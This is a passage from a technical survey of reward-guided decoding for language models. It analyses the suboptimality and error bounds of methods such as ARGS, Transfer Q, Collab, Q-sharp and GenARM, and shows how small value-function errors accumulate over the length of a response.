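while controlled decoding uses $e^{q/\beta}$. Take $\beta=0.1$ and two candidate tokens with success probabilities of 50% and 10%. The exact rule favours the first by a factor of 5, and controlled decoding by a factor of 55. For success probabilities of 0.1% and 0.01%, the exact factor is 7.2, but controlled decoding's is only 1.009. So at the same $\beta$, controlled decoding oversteers when success is likely and barely steers at all on the hardest problems, where guidance would help most.

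The two methods agree exactly when $V_\beta-V_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for all candidate tokens. This holds, for instance, if the reference model draws its tokens independently and the reward is a sum of per-token scores. It also holds approximately when $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of rewards.

### Whole-response reward models on fragments

A cheaper approach is to skip the value function and apply an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text. ARGS, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li introduced in *Alignment as Reward-Guided Search* (2024), does this. It gives each candidate token the score

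$$\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})+\frac1\beta\,\hat r(y_{1:h})$$

and either takes the highest-scoring token or samples in proportion to the exponential of the score. This has the same form as exact guidance, with $\hat r$ in place of the soft value.

However, the reward model was trained only on comparisons of complete responses. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can give fragments any scores. The training loss contains only the scores of finished responses, so changing a fragment's score leaves the loss unchanged. In the paper's extreme case, the model scores every finished response correctly and every fragment 0. Its training loss is perfect, yet ARGS would follow the reference model until the last token.

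A real network's scores for fragments depend on how it generalises from complete responses, and there is little reason to expect them to match the value function. For example, a reward model that has learned to penalise notes without an allergy section might penalise every note that hasn't reached that section yet.

Rashid and colleagues asked two people which of two summaries looked more promising and compared their choices with a reward model's. The choices matched 80% of the time for complete summaries, but only 50%, 43% and 50% of the time for summaries cut to a quarter, a half and three quarters of their length. This is weak evidence that the problem occurs in practice, because there were only about ten pairs at each length and people also find fragments hard to compare.

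### What training on fragments yields

Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on fragments as well. They cut both responses in a comparison to the same length and label the fragment of the preferred response as the winner. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, they prove that the learned scores satisfy

$$\sigma\left(\hat r(y_{1:i})-\hat r(y'_{1:j})\right)=\Pr\left(y\text{ preferred to }y'\mid y_{1:i},\,y'_{1:j}\right),\qquad\sigma(t)=\frac1{1+e^{-t}}.$$

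The proof uses the fact that the average log loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the true one. The scores of two fragments therefore reflect how often a response that begins with one beats a response that begins with the other in the preference data. The responses in that data may not come from the reference model.

The result also requires that each fragment have a single score and that differences between scores equal the log-odds for every pair. Averaging over completions can make this impossible, even if complete responses follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose fragment A leads to a reward of 4 or $-4$ with equal probability, B always leads to 0 and C always leads to 2. A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other, so their scores must be equal. But C beats B with log-odds of 2 and beats A with log-odds of 0.23. No set of scores fits all three comparisons,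 so training can only find a compromise, however flexible the network is.

Even where the equation holds, the scores aren't soft values. In the two-token example, suppose people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with the stated rewards. Then a response that begins with $a$ beats one that begins with $b$ exactly half the time. Training on fragments gives $a$ and $b$ equal scores, and the decoder picks each with probability 0.5, just as expected-reward guidance does.

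Rashid and colleagues also work out what their decoder samples from. For each length $i$, let $\pi_i$ be the tilted distribution over fragments of that length, with $\pi_i(y_{1:i})\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:i})\,e^{\hat r(y_{1:i})/\beta}$. The next-token distribution is then

$$\pi(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1})\propto\frac{\pi_i(y_{1:i})}{\pi_{i-1}(y_{1:i-1})}.$$

The denominator doesn't depend on the new token, so dividing by it only changes the normalisation. The ratio is the new token's conditional probability under $\pi_i$ if the first $i-1$ tokens of a sample from $\pi_i$ follow $\pi_{i-1}$, which is not always true. It is true at every length if $\hat r$ satisfies the soft Bellman equation, because $\hat r$ then gives each partial response the soft value of the scores it gives complete responses.

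This second theorem holds however the reward model was trained, so it applies equally to ARGS. The theoretical case for training on fragments therefore depends on the first result, which gives the scores a meaning. Rashid and colleagues present the mismatch with the whole-response objective as a necessary trade-off, because computing the exact conditional probabilities requires sums over exponentially many completions.

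### What exactness saves

Without a value function, rejection sampling from complete responses takes roughly $C_{\text{seq}}$ draws, where $C_{\text{seq}}$ is the tilted distribution's uniform coverage coefficient. With exact values, generating a response of $H$ tokens takes computation of order $C_{\text{act}}H$, up to logarithmic factors, where $C_{\text{act}}$ is the largest factor by which tilting raises the probability of any token given the tokens before it. A decoder that instead evaluates every candidate token needs one value per vocabulary entry at each step.

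Exact guidance can take exponentially less computation than rejecting complete responses, because small increases in each token's probability multiply over a long response. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the reference model writes random strings of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a response is acceptable if it contains no $c$. The target raises the probability of each $a$ or $b$ by a factor of 1.5. For 100 letters, rejecting complete responses takes $1.5^{100}$ draws on average, or about $4\times10^{17}$, while exact guidance takes 300 evaluations of the value function.

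Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any decoder that uses only complete responses needs a number of reward evaluations proportional to $C_{\text{seq}}$ in the worst case. Their proof uses a small, random set of good responses that is unknown to the decoder. Suppose one response in 100,000 has reward 1, the others have reward 0, and $\beta=0.072$. The tilted distribution then returns a good response about 91% of the time, while $C_{\text{seq}}$ is just under 100,000. A decoder that evaluates 25,000 responses has at most a 25% chance of finding a good one. If it finds none, it still knows almost nothing about which responses are good and can do little better than guess.

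For language models, the amount of computation per step still matters. Generating a 500-token response from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens requires 50 million values. A network that outputs the values of all next tokens at once needs only 500 passes. Rashid and colleagues instead score only the reference model's ten most likely next tokens, which would make the sampling inexact even with perfect values.

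### Why exact values are rarely available

The soft value of the empty response is $\beta\log Z$, so an exact value function contains the sum over all responses that made the tilted distribution hard to sample from. Exact guidance therefore moves the difficulty from sampling to computing the values, rather than removing it.

Exact values can be hard to compute even for simple rewards. Suppose each response is a list of true-or-false settings for the variables in a logical formula, the reference model is uniform, and the reward is 1 if the settings satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. Computing the maximum value of a partial list then amounts to deciding whether any completion satisfies the formula, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Computing the expected reward or the soft value amounts to counting the satisfying completions, which is at least as hard. Rohatgi and colleagues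 describe value functions as a generalisation of the counting oracles in theoretical computer science, which return the number of solutions to a problem.

The number of sampled completions needed to estimate a value depends on how the value is defined. For rewards between 0 and 1, 2,500 completions are always enough to estimate the expected reward with a standard error of 0.01. The soft value can take many more, because it depends heavily on rare, high-scoring completions. With $n$ samples, its standard error is about $\beta\sqrt{(C_\beta-1)/n}$, where $C_\beta$ is here the coverage coefficient of the tilted distribution over completions. In the earlier example, in which one output in a thousand scores 1 and $\beta=0.1$, a standard error of 0.01 takes about 91,000 samples. The maximum is harder still to estimate, because no number of samples rules out a better completion that hasn't appeared.

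A decoder would need such an estimate for every candidate token at every step, so developers usually train a network to predict the values. The expected reward is the easiest training target, but optimising the whole-response objective requires guidance by the soft value.

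## Suboptimality bounds when the value function is borrowed or learned

Exact values are rarely available, so a decoder uses substitutes. It can borrow them from a model already trained for the same reward, by letting that model finish a partial response and scoring the result, or a developer can train a network to predict the values. The theorems about both approaches bound the loss in the reward that steers the decoder. If that reward is a proxy, they don't bound the loss in true quality.

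### Borrowing values from an aligned model

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, start with a borrowed model $\pi_b$. They assume that it is exactly the tilted distribution for the target reward $r$ at some strength $\beta$. Their decoder steers this model, instead of the reference model, by its own expected reward:

$$\hat\pi(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})\propto\pi_b(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})\,e^{V_b(y_{1:h})/\alpha},\qquad V_b(y_{1:h})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[r(y)\mid y_{1:h}\right].$$

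This is controlled decoding with the borrowed model in place of the reference model, and $\alpha$ is the price of moving away from the borrowed model. Let $\pi^*$ always return a response with the highest possible reward, let $H$ be the maximum number of tokens, and let rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The theorem has two parts, a suboptimality bound and a distance bound:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]&\le\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_b),\\\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})&\le\left(\frac1\beta+\frac H\alpha\right)R_{\max}.\end{aligned}$$

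The proof of the suboptimality bound compares both $\pi^*$ and the decoder with the borrowed model:

- The borrowed model maximises $J_\beta$, so $J_\beta(\pi^*)\le J_\beta(\pi_b)$. Rearranging this and dropping a negative term shows that the borrowed model earns at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ less than $\pi^*$.
- At each step, the decoder maximises the expected value of $V_b$ minus $\alpha$ times the next-token divergence from the borrowed model. It could copy the borrowed model at no cost, so steering must raise the expected value by at least $\alpha$ times that divergence. Over a whole response, these gains add up to at least $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)$.

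The main term of the bound therefore comes entirely from the borrowed model. A developer who used that model without steering would get the same guarantee, except for the correction term. The theorem still shows that steering with exact values never lowers the expected reward, and this part of the proof works for any borrowed model, optimal or not.

Even the correction understates the benefit of steering. Suppose a single token determines the reward, and the borrowed model picks the good option (reward 1) half the time and the bad one (reward 0) otherwise. At $\alpha=0.1$, the decoder almost always picks the good option, which raises the expected reward by 0.50, but the correction is only 0.07. The bound subtracts the correction, so it is tightest where the correction is largest, yet Chakraborty and colleagues suggest choosing $\alpha$ to minimise the correction.

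### When the main term is informative

If a single response has the highest reward, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is minus the log of its probability under the reference model. For a 200-token clinical note whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.5, this is $200\log2$, or about 139 nats. With rewards between 0 and 1, the main term is then below 1 only if $\beta$ is below about 0.007.

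Much of this weakness comes from comparing the decoder with the single best response. The same proof works for any comparator policy, and one with lower expected reward can have a far smaller divergence. The table gives the main term for three comparators.

| Comparator | KL divergence | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single best 200-token note | 139 nats | 13.9 | 1.39 | 0.14 |
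| A random note from the best 1% | 4.6 nats | 0.46 | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| A random note from the best 10% | 2.3 nats | 0.23 | 0.023 | 0.002 |

If the notes' rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best tenth averages 0.95. At $\beta=0.1$, the bound guarantees the decoder at least 0.72, compared with 0.50 for the reference model. The borrowed model would average 0.90 even without steering.

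The bound is also more useful for questions with right and wrong answers, because every correct answer has the highest reward. If the reference model is correct 10% of the time, the main term at $\beta=0.1$ is 0.23. That value is informative but very loose, since an exactly optimal borrowed model would be wrong only about 0.04% of the time.

Exact optimality is the hardest assumption to defend. In their tests of direct transfer, Chakraborty and colleagues borrowed from models already trained with DPO, which fits a language model directly to preference comparisons, but they took the target reward from a separate reward model. A DPO model need not be the tilted distribution for that reward model's scores, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that DPO can fall well below the best achievable trade-off between reward and divergence.

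If the borrowed model falls short of the maximum of $J_\beta$ by $s$, the suboptimality bound still holds with $s$ added. By the shortfall identity, $s$ equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_b\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. Measuring $s$ this way requires the normaliser $Z$, so a developer would usually have to estimate the borrowed model's reward directly. Once the developer has that estimate, the bound's main term adds little information.

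### The distance from the reference model

The distance bound grows with the maximum length. Chakraborty and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ and responses of up to 2,048 tokens, for which the bound exceeds 2,000 nats even if rewards are at most 1, whereas best-of-1000 stays within 5.91 nats. A decoder that always returned the same 2,048-token response, with an average token probability of 0.5, would have a distance of only about 1,420 nats, so the bound doesn't rule it out.

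With exact values, the dependence on length is unnecessary. The suboptimality proof already shows that steering gains at least $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)$ in expected reward. No gain can exceed $R_{\max}$, so this divergence is at most $R_{\max}/\alpha$. The borrowed model makes no response more than $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model does. Combining the two gives

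$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\left(\frac1\beta+\frac1\alpha\right)R_{\max}.$$

For $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the limit is 11 nats instead of 2,058.

This sharper version fails if the value estimates are inconsistent from one token to the next. The original bound holds for any estimates between 0 and $R_{\max}$, provided the decoder considers the whole vocabulary. The published algorithm considers ten candidate tokens at each step and estimates each value from a single completion, so neither version covers it exactly. It also takes a lot of computation, since a 200-token note requires about 2,000 completions, or roughly 200,000 generated tokens.

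Chakraborty and colleagues also propose an indirect version for a borrowed model that is optimal for a different reward $r_b$. It weights each completion in proportion to $e^{(r-r_b)/\beta}$ to correct for the difference. Their theorem doesn't cover this version, and the correction can be very noisy. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the weights of two completions can differ by a factor of almost 500 million. An average over a few completions would then depend mostly on whether one of the rare, heavily weighted ones appeared.

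### Switching between several models

A clinic might have one model that writes accurate notes and another that writes readable ones. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) proposes switching between such models token by token. For each candidate token and each model $\pi_j$, the decoder estimates the target reward the response would receive if $\pi_j$ wrote the rest of it. It subtracts $\alpha$ times the divergence of $\pi_j$'s next-token distribution from the reference model's, and picks the token with the highest result.

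The theorem assumes that each model is optimal, at strength $\beta$, for its own unknown reward $r_j$. Let $\delta_j$ be the largest difference between $r_j$ and the target reward on any response, and let $k_j$ be the next-token divergence of $\pi_j$ from the reference model. The theorem bounds the loss in expected target reward from a given partial response onwards by

$$\min_j\left\{\delta_j+\alpha k_j\right\}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

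The last term is the same as in transfer decoding, except that it covers only the rest of the response. It has the same problem with long responses.

The proof supports the bound only with $2\delta_j$ in place of $\delta_j$, because it switches from the target reward to $r_j$ and back, and each switch adds an error of up to $\delta_j$. The bound with a single $\delta_j$ can fail. Suppose there is only one model, and the next token is $a$ or $b$. After $a$, the final reward is 0.60 or 0.40, depending on the token that follows. After $b$, it is 0.41. The model's own reward is about 0.50 for both completions of $a$, but very slightly higher for the worse one, so $\delta_1$ is about 0.1. For very small $\beta$, the model nearly always finishes $a$ badly. The decoder therefore values $a$ at 0.40, picks $b$ and ends up 0.19 below the best response, while the stated bound is only about 0.10 for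 very small $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The penalty term raises a similar problem, because the proof assumes without justification that the decoder's expected reward, minus its own penalty, is at least as high as any single model's. This follows from the same token-by-token argument as in transfer decoding when there is no penalty, but with one, the decoder may give up some expected reward at each token to use a model closer to the reference. A safe proof has to add up these losses over the response. If each could be as large as 0.05, they could total 10 over 200 tokens.

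The optimality premise holds for practically every model, because any model $\pi_j$ is exactly optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi_j/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided it never produces a response that the reference model can't. The more restrictive assumption is that some $\delta_j$ is small.

This condition is hard to satisfy for long responses. Suppose a model makes every token of one 500-token note 5% more likely than the reference model does, and leaves another note's probability unchanged. At $\beta=0.1$, its own reward differs by 2.4 between the two notes. A target reward between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1 between them, so $2\delta_j$ is at least 1.4, and the bound is uninformative.

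The bound takes the best $j$ and contains no term for the benefit of combining models, so it doesn't support Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion that it guarantees an improvement over the best single model. A stronger conclusion holds when $\alpha=0$ and the decoder has the exact values and considers every token. It then achieves at least as much expected target reward as any of the models would by finishing the response alone.

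### Learning the soft value

The theorems above assume the decoder already has its values, so they don't address how much data it takes to learn them. Zhou and colleagues prove a learning guarantee for Q♯, which trains a network to predict the soft value. The guarantee bounds the shortfall on $J_\beta$, so it concerns reaching the tilted distribution rather than the highest possible reward.

Q♯ learns the distribution of final rewards under the reference model, given each partial response and next token. A developer can compute the soft value for any $\beta$ from this distribution, so they can change the steering strength without retraining.

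The central assumption is realizability, which here means that the class of functions the network can represent includes one that gives the exact reward distribution for every partial response. For right-or-wrong tasks, this distribution reduces to the probability that the reference model completes the response correctly.

Many earlier theorems about learning values also assume Bellman completeness. Roughly, this means that if the learner computes values for the current step using any function in the class as its estimate for the next step, the result is also in the class. Unlike realizability, completeness can fail when the class is enlarged. Zhou and colleagues avoid this stronger assumption because their target, the reward distribution under the reference model, stays fixed during training. They also assume, as in their formula for the soft value, that each token choice determines the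 next partial response.

In the version that they analyse, each training round handles every position $h$ in the response as follows:

1. The current decoder writes the first $h-1$ tokens.
2. The algorithm picks the next token uniformly at random from all $A$ possible tokens.
3. The reference model finishes the response, and the algorithm records its reward.

The network then updates its estimate by maximum likelihood. The current decoder generates the opening tokens because a value function that is accurate on the reference model's output may be inaccurate on the unusual partial responses that steering produces.

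### The regret bound and the role of variance

Let $\pi^k$ be the decoder in round $k$. For a finite class of $N$ functions that satisfies realizability, the average shortfall over $K$ rounds is, with 95% probability, at most a constant times

$$A R_{\max}\left(\sqrt{\frac{H\,v\,L}{K}}+\frac{E\,L}{K}\right),\qquad L=\log(20N).$$

In this formula, $v$ is the average of the variance of $e^{r/\beta}$ divided by its squared mean, where the variance is over the reference model's completions. The factor $E$ is the largest value that $e^{(R_{\max}-V_\beta)/\beta}$ takes.

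The bound depends on variance because the learner computes the average reward from an estimated distribution. Let $D$ be the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the estimated and true reward distributions. The error in the average is at most a constant times the standard deviation times $D$, plus the range times $D^2$. When nearly every completion earns the same reward, the standard deviation is close to zero and only the much smaller $D^2$ term remains. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ instead of $1/\sqrt K$.

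At any partial response, the variance ratio equals $C_\beta-1$, where $C_\beta$ is the coverage coefficient of the tilted distribution over completions. So the values are hard to learn at the same partial responses where they are hard to estimate by sampling.

For right-or-wrong tasks, let $p$ be the reference model's chance of finishing correctly. The variance ratio is then at most $(1-p)/p$ and $E$ is at most the largest $1/p$, for any $\beta$. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the bound need not depend on $\beta$ if the reference model has a sufficient chance of success.

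That condition has to hold for partial responses, which is much more demanding than a good success rate from the start. A partial solution that has already committed to a wrong final answer has $p=0$, so $1/p$ is infinite. The general theorem still applies, with $E$ as large as $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. But a partial response with $p=0$ has no variance. The variance ratio is worst when success is possible but very unlikely. At $\beta=0.1$, it reaches about 5,500 when $p$ is about 1 in 22,000.

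The number of rounds is very large even under favourable assumptions. Suppose there are 200 tokens and 1,000 candidate functions, $p=0.1$ everywhere, and the unspecified constant is one. With ten possible tokens at each step, reaching an average shortfall of 0.1 takes about 180 million rounds, each with 200 completions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it takes about $1.8\times10^{16}$ rounds. The factor $A$ appears because the algorithm tries next tokens at random, while the decoder may concentrate on a single one.

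Zhou and colleagues collected far less data in practice, with 16 samples per question in each of two rounds. Their practical algorithm omits the random token and trains on every later position in the same response, so its training examples aren't independent. The theorem therefore supports the choice of training target and the repeated data collection, but a developer can't use it to decide how much data to collect.

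### If no function in the class is right

Realizability can be unrealistic even for simple rewards. In the earlier example of a logical formula, probably no network of practical size can represent the exact values for every formula.

Without realizability, the bound no longer goes to zero. Suppose the best function in the class still has an average KL error of $\kappa$ nats per prediction. Over $K$ rounds, these errors add about $HK\kappa$ to $L$. More data then can't reduce the bound below roughly

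$$A R_{\max}\left(H\sqrt{v\kappa}+EH\kappa\right).$$

With ten possible tokens and the same favourable numbers, keeping the limit below 0.1 requires $\kappa$ to be less than a billionth of a nat. Predicting a success probability of 11% when the true one is 10% gives an error of about 0.0005 nats, which raises the limit to almost 150.

Actual performance can be much better than that. If all candidate tokens at a step have the same true success probability and the network overestimates it for every one of them in this way, the decoder's choice doesn't change. So realizability is sufficient for learning the tilted distribution but not necessary for good decoding. When realizability fails, a useful guarantee has to depend on which errors change the choice of token.

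### Writing the reward as a log probability

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid a separate value function by giving the reward model the form of a language model. Its reward for a complete response is a sum of log probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_h\log\pi_r(y_h\mid x,y_{1:h-1}).$$

The reward model $\pi_r$ is fit to comparisons of complete responses. The decoder then samples each next token with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\pi_r^{1/\beta}$, so each token requires one pass through each model. *UniARM* (2026) uses the same form of reward to balance several objectives.

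The GenARM theorem is about which rewards this form can express. Two rewards are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, because they then give the same tilted distribution. Every reward is equivalent to a log probability, as one can see by subtracting the log of a normaliser:

$$\log\pi_r(y\mid x)=r(x,y)-\log\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}.$$

The chain rule of probability then splits $\log\pi_r(y\mid x)$ into one term per token.

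This shows that the form excludes no reward, but the decoder still doesn't sample from the tilted distribution in general, because the theorem concerns probabilities of whole responses and the decoder normalises at every token. In the two-token example from the previous section (rewards of 1 for $aa$, 0 for $ab$ and 0.5 for the rest), the theorem's $\pi_r$ gives $a$ a first-token probability of 0.53. The decoder then picks $a$ first with probability 0.62, while the tilted distribution gives it 0.79. The decoder scores 0.698 on $J_\beta$, and the maximum is 0.717.

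To make the decoder exact, $\pi_r$ would need different next-token probabilities, proportional to $e^{V_\beta}$, where $V_\beta$ is the soft value. But it would then score $aa$ 0.71 above $ba$, instead of the correct 0.50, and so would fit people's comparisons less well. The form therefore allows accurate rewards or exact decoding, but in general no single $\pi_r$ gives both. The size of the mismatch also depends on a scale setting in the training loss. In this example, one setting removes the mismatch because the reference model is uniform.

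The theorem also allows any distribution $\pi_r$, but a real network can represent only some of them. Computing the theorem's next-token probabilities requires summing over all completions, which is also why exact values are hard to compute. If the network can't represent the right $\pi_r$, the theorem gives no bound on the resulting loss.

### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

Developers usually fit $r$ to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which makes strong predictions about preferences because it equates their log-odds with differences in reward. For example, if physicians prefer note A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time.

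The model also fixes the size of reward differences. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can win more than 73% of its comparisons with any other. A 99% preference requires a reward difference of 4.6. Bounds that assume rewards between 0 and 1 therefore apply only after the rewards, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are all divided by the same factor. In the original units, the limits on lost reward and divergence grow with $R_{\max}$.

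A single score per response also hides disagreement between people. Suppose 60% of physicians always prefer a short note and 40% always prefer a long one. The fitted rewards differ by only 0.41, the same as if every physician were nearly indifferent. If the reference model writes both equally often, tilting at $\beta=0.1$ returns the short note 98% of the time.

Transfer decoding also relies on the Bradley–Terry model when the borrowed language model was trained with DPO. DPO recovers the tilted distribution only if preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the network can represent that distribution, and the comparisons cover the relevant responses.

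If preferences don't follow the model, the fitted reward can depend on which pairs people compared. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the three responses get the same score. If the data contain no comparisons between A and C, the fit places A 0.81 above C, although most people prefer C. The theorems still hold for this fitted reward, so a decoder with no shortfall would favour A over C.

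## How small value errors grow with response length

A learned value function is never exact, and a decoder that steers every token uses it hundreds of times per response. Rohatgi and colleagues show in an ICLR 2026 paper that token-by-token guidance can turn a small error in each value into a large error in the finished response. The larger error is the distance between the decoder's output and the tilted distribution, together with the resulting shortfall on $J_\beta$. It does not include any loss in true reward from a poor proxy.

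They measure errors in the average weight

$$W(y_{1:h})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y_{1:h}\right],$$

which equals $e^{V_\beta/\beta}$, the multiplier that exact guidance derives from the soft value $V_\beta$. An estimate $\hat W$ has relative error $\varepsilon$ if it is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of $W$ for every partial response. At $\beta=0.1$, a relative error of 10% corresponds to an error of less than 0.01 in the soft value.

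### A slight preference for one letter

In the earlier example of random strings of $a$, $b$ and $c$, a string is acceptable if it contains no $c$. Acceptable strings have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so $W$ is $(2/3)^{H-h}$ for a string of $h$ letters with no $c$ so far.

Suppose the estimate is too high by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ whenever the latest letter is $a$, and exact otherwise. The target distribution gives $a$ and $b$ equal probability, but the decoder picks $a$ with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$, which is 52.4% for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

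The bias is hard to see in a short string. Over 100 letters, the target produces 50 $a$'s on average with a standard deviation of 5, and the decoder produces 52.4. But the difference in means grows in proportion to $H$, while the standard deviation grows only as $\sqrt H$. The total variation distance is therefore approximately

$$2\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{4+2\varepsilon}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. While the distance is small, it is about $0.2\,\varepsilon\sqrt H$.

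| Length $H$ | Average number of $a$'s, target | Average number of $a$'s, decoder | Total variation distance | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 | 0.11 nats |
| 400 | 200 | 209.5 | 0.37 | 0.45 nats |
| 1,600 | 800 | 838.1 | 0.66 | 1.81 nats |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 | 11.3 nats |

At 10,000 letters, the decoder is about 85,000 times less likely than the target to write any given string with equal numbers of $a$'s and $b$'s, although such strings are typical of the target.

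Every string the decoder writes is still acceptable, because the estimate correctly gives any string with a $c$ a value of zero. That is enough for a user who wants just one acceptable string, but the output is less varied, which matters if the aim is to preserve the reference model's behaviour.

The distance from the target is the same if the estimate overrates $a$ at some positions and $b$ at others, even though these errors cancel in the count of $a$'s. Swapping the names of the two letters at the positions where it overrates $b$ recovers the original example.

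### How fast the errors can build up

The general upper bound that Rohatgi and colleagues prove for token-by-token guidance is $H\sqrt{2\log(1+\varepsilon)}$, which for a 10% error exceeds 1 from the third token onwards. A sharper bound matches the example. At each step, the decoder's next-token distribution is the target's, reweighted by $\hat W/W$ and rescaled. This ratio lies between $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and Hoeffding's lemma then limits the KL divergence of that step to $\frac12\log^2(1+\varepsilon)$. Adding up the steps and applying Pinsker's inequality gives

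$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\le\frac H2\log^2(1+\varepsilon),\qquad \mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi,\pi_\beta)\le\frac{\sqrt H}{2}\log(1+\varepsilon).$$

So in the worst case, the distance grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. By the shortfall identity, the shortfall on $J_\beta$ is at most $\beta$ times the first bound, which grows in proportion to $H$. For a 10% error, the distance bound stays below 1 for responses of up to about 440 tokens.

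Rohatgi and colleagues also give a version of the three-letter example with a KL penalty, in which the soft value is too high by $\varepsilon_Q$ after each $a$. They state that the shortfall is at least of order $\min(\varepsilon_Q,\beta)\cdot H$. The growth with $H$ is correct, but the proof leaves out a negative term of the KL divergence. For errors well below $\beta$, the shortfall is much smaller, about $\varepsilon_Q^2H/(9\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$, $\varepsilon_Q=0.01$ and 100 tokens, it is 0.011, while the inequality in the proof gives at least 0.22. The stated rate is correct once $\varepsilon_Q$ is comparable to $\beta$.

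### A value that arrives one step late

In a second example, each token is 0 or 1, the reference model picks at random, and the reward is the fraction of 1s. With $\beta=1/H$, the tilted distribution gives 1 a probability of 73% at each step. Suppose the estimate for a partial response is the exact value of that response without its latest token.

This estimate is within a factor of 1.86 of the truth at any length. But it gives both candidate tokens the same value, so the decoder behaves exactly like the reference model. Its expected reward is 0.50 instead of 0.73, and its $J_\beta$ score is 0.50 instead of 0.62. The KL divergence from the target is 0.12 nats per token, or 12 nats for a 100-token response.

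The late value is still useful because it shows whether the previous token was a good choice. A decoder that backtracks can use this information to decide when to delete tokens. In tests on continuous generation, *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) found that a backtracking method recovered the target under value errors that distorted ordinary guidance.

### Why consistent value functions escape

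An estimate is consistent if its value for every partial response equals the average of its values one token later, with tokens drawn from the reference model:

$$\hat W(y_{1:h-1})=\mathbb{E}_{y_h\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\hat W(y_{1:h})\right].$$

Applying this repeatedly up to the last token shows that $\hat W$ is the exact value function for the reward implied by its weights on complete responses, though that reward may differ from the intended one. Exact guidance then samples from that reward's tilted distribution, so the only error comes from the difference between those weights and the intended ones. Rohatgi and colleagues bound the distance between the resulting distribution and the intended one by $\sqrt{2\log(1+\varepsilon)}$, or 0.44 for a 10% error. The Hoeffding argument, applied once to whole responses, improves this to 0.05, and neither bound depends on response length.

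The three-letter estimate can't be both consistent and accurate to within 10% if it favours $a$ at every step, because consistency would require it to give a string of 100 $a$'s about 14,000 times the weight of a string of 100 $b$'s ($1.1^{100}\approx14{,}000$). If the estimate instead overrates only strings that end in $a$, consistency raises the value of every shorter acceptable string by the same 5%, so the decoder's choice doesn't change until the last letter. The distance from the target is then 0.024 at any length.

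A developer can guarantee consistency by defining the values through a second language model $\tilde\pi$:

$$\hat W(y_{1:h})=\hat W(y_{1:h-1})\,\frac{\tilde\pi(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})}.$$

These values are implicit because training fits $\tilde\pi$ and the values follow from it. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that consistency explains why *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found implicit values more effective than explicit ones for steering individual tokens.

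However, guidance with implicit values just samples from $\tilde\pi$, so the theorem shows only that the decoder is as good as the second model. The dependence on length is now in the theorem's premise. If $\tilde\pi$ makes each token of one 500-token note 1% too likely, its weight for that note is too high by a factor of 145. The advantage is also easily lost, because a developer who raises the ratio $\tilde\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to a power to steer harder generally loses consistency.

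Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, study values that satisfy the consistency equation approximately. Their one-step error, also called the Bellman error, is $\varepsilon$ if the two sides of the equation are always within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. Assuming the final weights are correct, they prove that token-by-token guidance ends up within $2H\varepsilon$ of the target. The original three-letter estimate has a one-step error of 5%, so the bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance, at ten letters and is uninformative from there on.

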